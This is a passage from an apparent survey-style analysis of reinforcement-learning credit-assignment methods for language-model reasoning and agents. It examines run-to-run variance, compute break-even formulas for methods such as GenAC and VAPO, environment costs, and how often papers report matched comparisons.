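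Repeated runs show how large a lead must be before it is unlikely to be chance. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, GRPO's average over six benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across three runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 points, so a lead of less than about 1.2 points could easily be chance. Agents' results can vary much more. TreeHCA had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on HotpotQA, which would raise the threshold to 6.5 points. Averaging three runs of each method would lower the two thresholds to about 0.7 and 3.8 points.

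Comparing methods at one rollout budget is also not enough. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) compared methods using the same total number of rollouts. A method that trains on a single example did well with 5,000 to 10,000 rollouts but stopped improving as the budget grew, so a comparison at 10,000 rollouts alone would have overrated it.

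### How often papers meet these conditions

Few papers meet all of these conditions. Zhang fully audited 42 of the survey's 69 papers, 15 on reasoning and 27 on agents, including multi-agent systems.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole rollout | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method itself | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
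| The added cost of the credit method, as a number | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. Twelve described the extra resources required without giving figures, and six did not mention them. Only one of the 15 reasoning papers repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 agent papers. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation.

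The counts describe what papers report, and the 42 papers are not a random sample. Still, most published gains of a point or two are reported without the evidence needed to tell them from chance. Zhang's proposed checklist requires reporting total GPU-hours but only recommends repeated runs, which seems too lenient for gains this small.

Zhang also concludes that no paper systematically answers the main question about compute, which is whether to use a fixed budget for more rollouts with crude credit or fewer rollouts with precise credit. Zhang's guess is that precise credit becomes the better choice as rollouts get longer. Wei and colleagues' study of batch size, which is not among the 69 papers, comes closest to an answer. Its results fit the guess, since value models stayed useful up to larger batches on terminal tasks than on short mathematics answers, but it tested only value models.

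### Break-even for a more expensive method

Suppose a method uses c times as much compute per iteration as its baseline and reaches the same score in a fraction s of the iterations. Its total compute is c × s times the baseline's, so it saves compute only if s is below 1/c.

GenAC, the value model that reasons before it predicts, uses 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as PPO. It therefore uses less compute overall only if it reaches the target in under 48% of PPO's iterations. If it needs 60%, it uses 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26 times as much compute as PPO, even though it learns more from each rollout.

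The threshold drops to 26% of the iterations against GRPO, which has no value model. The paper counts 2 units of work for each token a model generates or reads and 6 for each token it trains on. GRPO generates each answer, reads it once and trains on it, for 10 units per token. PPO's value model also reads and trains on the answer, which adds 8. GenAC's value model processes about 3.5 tokens per answer token, because it writes about 300 tokens of analysis for every 120 answer tokens. GenAC therefore uses about 10 + 8 × 3.5 = 38 units per answer token, or 3.8 times as many as GRPO.

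GenAC's value model also needs training before the main run starts. With this one-off cost measured as I iterations of the baseline, and N the number of iterations the baseline needs, the condition becomes

$$s < \frac{1 - I/N}{c}$$

By the paper's figures, preparing GenAC's value model takes as much compute as 140 iterations of GRPO. GenAC would have to reach GRPO's final score in about 16 iterations to match the compute of a 200-iteration GRPO run. In a comparison with PPO that includes PPO's own value pretraining, GenAC would have about 73 iterations. A team that trains several policies from the same starting model could reuse the value model and spread the compute for preparing it across those runs.

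GenAC could also use less compute. Making five predictions per answer instead of 33 would reduce its compute to 2.1 times GRPO's, and training the value model on only a small sample of its predictions would reduce it to 2.3 times. The researchers calculated these savings but did not measure how much accuracy the changes would lose. They also counted generating a token as the same work as reading one, although generation runs one token at a time and usually takes longer.

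### When the environment costs more than the model

The calculation changes for agents whose rollouts spend most of their budget on sandboxes, test suites or paid services. If the environment accounts for a share e of the baseline's cost, and the credit method adds work only for the models, the relative cost per iteration falls from c to

$$e + (1-e)\,c$$

For a method with c = 2.1:

| Environment's share of the baseline's cost | Relative cost per iteration | Must reach the target in under | Total cost if it needs 60% of the iterations |
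|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.10 | 48% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 65% | 0.93 |
| 80% | 1.22 | 82% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 90% | 0.67 |

A method that wastes compute on mathematics can save more than a quarter of the cost when the environment accounts for 80% of it. Expensive environments therefore favour value models, token weights and turn comparisons, which reuse rollouts the agent has already completed.

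Resampling offers no such saving, because every branch runs the environment again. Zhang puts the time to reset a sandbox at seconds to minutes. Suppose a reset takes 60 seconds and each of an agent's 60 turns takes 5 seconds, so that a rollout takes 360 seconds. Four branches from the halfway point take 210 seconds each, which raises the total environment time to 1,200 seconds, or 3.3 times as much. Running the branches in parallel would shorten the wait but leave the total environment time unchanged.

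### VAPO's saving in steps

The best-known efficiency claim for a value model is that *VAPO* matched DAPO's score in 60% of the update steps. In both papers, each round samples 512 prompts with 16 answers each, 8,192 in all, and makes 16 updates from them, so 60% of the steps also means 60% of the rollouts the model trains on.

However, DAPO generates more answers than it trains on. Its dynamic sampling discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. VAPO's settings include no such filter, so its saving in generated answers is probably larger than 40%. But VAPO needs 50 steps to prepare its value model. If each is a full sampling round, they add about a sixth to the run's roughly 310 rounds.

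The VAPO paper doesn't report compute or running times, but the compute units above allow a rough estimate. A value model of the same size as the policy makes each step take 18 units instead of 10, so 60% of the steps would take 1.08 times as much compute as DAPO. If DAPO generates 50% more answers than it keeps, each of its steps takes 11 units and the ratio falls to 0.98. VAPO therefore probably saved little compute, although it learned more from each rollout. Part of its gain comes from an imitation term unrelated to credit assignment.

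Steps are also a poor measure of time. *RLEP* (2025), which studies reusing successful answers from earlier training, reports that a smaller DAPO run took about 220 seconds per step at first and 360 seconds after step 230, as filling each batch required generating more and more extra answers. A version without dynamic sampling and with larger mini-batches took about 160 seconds per step and reached slightly higher final accuracy. The same credit method would have looked much faster against the first version than against the second.

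### Studies that match rollouts or compute

The table lists comparisons where both sides used the same number of rollouts or where the researchers measured the compute each side used. The tasks differ, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared across rows.

| Study and signal | Held equal | Result | Added cost | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, CompPO value model | Rollouts and tuning | 61.4 against 53.8 for GRPO | Not recorded | 5 each |
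| *Bringing Value Models Back*, ordinary value model | Rollouts | 50.9 against 50.0 for GRPO | 1.8× compute per iteration | 3 each |
| *Bringing Value Models Back*, GenAC | Rollouts | 51.9 against 50.0 for GRPO | 3.8× compute per iteration | 1 against 3 |
| *VAPO*, value model | Rollouts kept per step | DAPO's score in 60% of the steps | A value model, cost not reported | 3 against a published score |
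| Wei and colleagues, value model for terminal agents | Final score | 91 GPU-hours against 342 for GRPO with small batches | Included | 1 each |
| Feng and colleagues, GiGPO | Rollouts | 86.1 against 72.8 for GRPO on ALFWorld | Half a second per six-minute iteration | 3 each |
| Cui and colleagues, PRIME | Rollouts per round | Same training reward in 40% of the rounds | 1.28× time per round | 1 each |
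| Zhao and colleagues, judge with decayed weight | Rollouts | 0.447 against 0.413 for outcome reward | Judge calls and nearly twice the tool calls | 1 each |

PRIME and the judge change the reward, while the other methods only estimate credit. PRIME's saving applies to its training reward and was less clear on held-out problems. GiGPO adds almost no overhead, so its gain should hold under any of these calculations, though a better-tuned GRPO came close to GiGPO's score in another team's runs.

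Only Wei and colleagues measured total compute on both sides, and their result reverses in GRPO's favour at large batches.

Most rows lack a baseline that spends the credit method's extra compute on more rollouts. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives an idea of what such a baseline might gain. It ran GRPO with different group sizes for the same number of steps and recorded the peak score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages are:

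| Policy size | 16 answers per prompt | More answers per prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 43.1 | 45.9 (128 answers) | 2.7 |
| 4B | 47.0 | 49.5 (64 answers) | 2.5 |
| 8B | 49.3 | 49.4 (64 answers) | 0.1 |
| 14B | 56.0 | 59.6 (64 answers) | 3.6 |

Quadrupling the number of rollouts gained between 0.1 and 3.6 points. GenAC beat GRPO by 1.9 points with 3.8 times the compute. That lead is within this range, so GenAC needs to be tested against a GRPO run with the same compute. The two papers use different settings, so this comparison doesn't show that GRPO would have caught up.

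### What developers' training reports name

Developers' choices are another kind of evidence, because they pay for training at full scale. Their published methods do not agree on an estimator:

- **ByteDance Seed**, the company's AI research group, published DAPO in March 2025, with the group average as its baseline. Four weeks later it published VAPO, with a value model and GAE, on the same 32-billion-parameter starting model.
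- **DeepSeek** used GRPO for R1-Zero, the first stage of its R1 project, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).
- **MiniMax** introduced CISPO with its M1 model. *APPO* (2026) describes it as a different way of clipping the weights that correct for changes in the policy.
- **Qwen**, Alibaba's model team, introduced GSPO, which Shi and colleagues also class as a change to the update step.
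- **Zhipu** trained GLM-5.2 with SAO, which uses a value model and GAE and needs only one rollout per prompt.

The names CISPO and GSPO describe how training limits each update. That choice is separate from how training estimates advantages, so the names are not evidence for or against finer credit assignment.

A training report shows that a method worked for one model at large scale, but rarely that it beat an alternative with the same tuning and compute. Developers also choose methods for practical reasons, such as GRPO's lower memory use. SAO suits systems whose rollouts finish at different times, because no rollout has to wait for the rest of its group. According to the DAPO paper, the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 leave out key training details, so the published methods may not include everything the strongest models rely on.

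DeepSeek rejected step scorers early in developing R1, before its January 2025 report and before nearly every method in the table of matched comparisons appeared. In Wei and colleagues' runs, the value model's advantage disappeared at batches of one or two thousand rollouts, which a large developer can easily run. A large developer's choice of GRPO is therefore weak evidence about what would work best for a team that can run only 128 rollouts per update.
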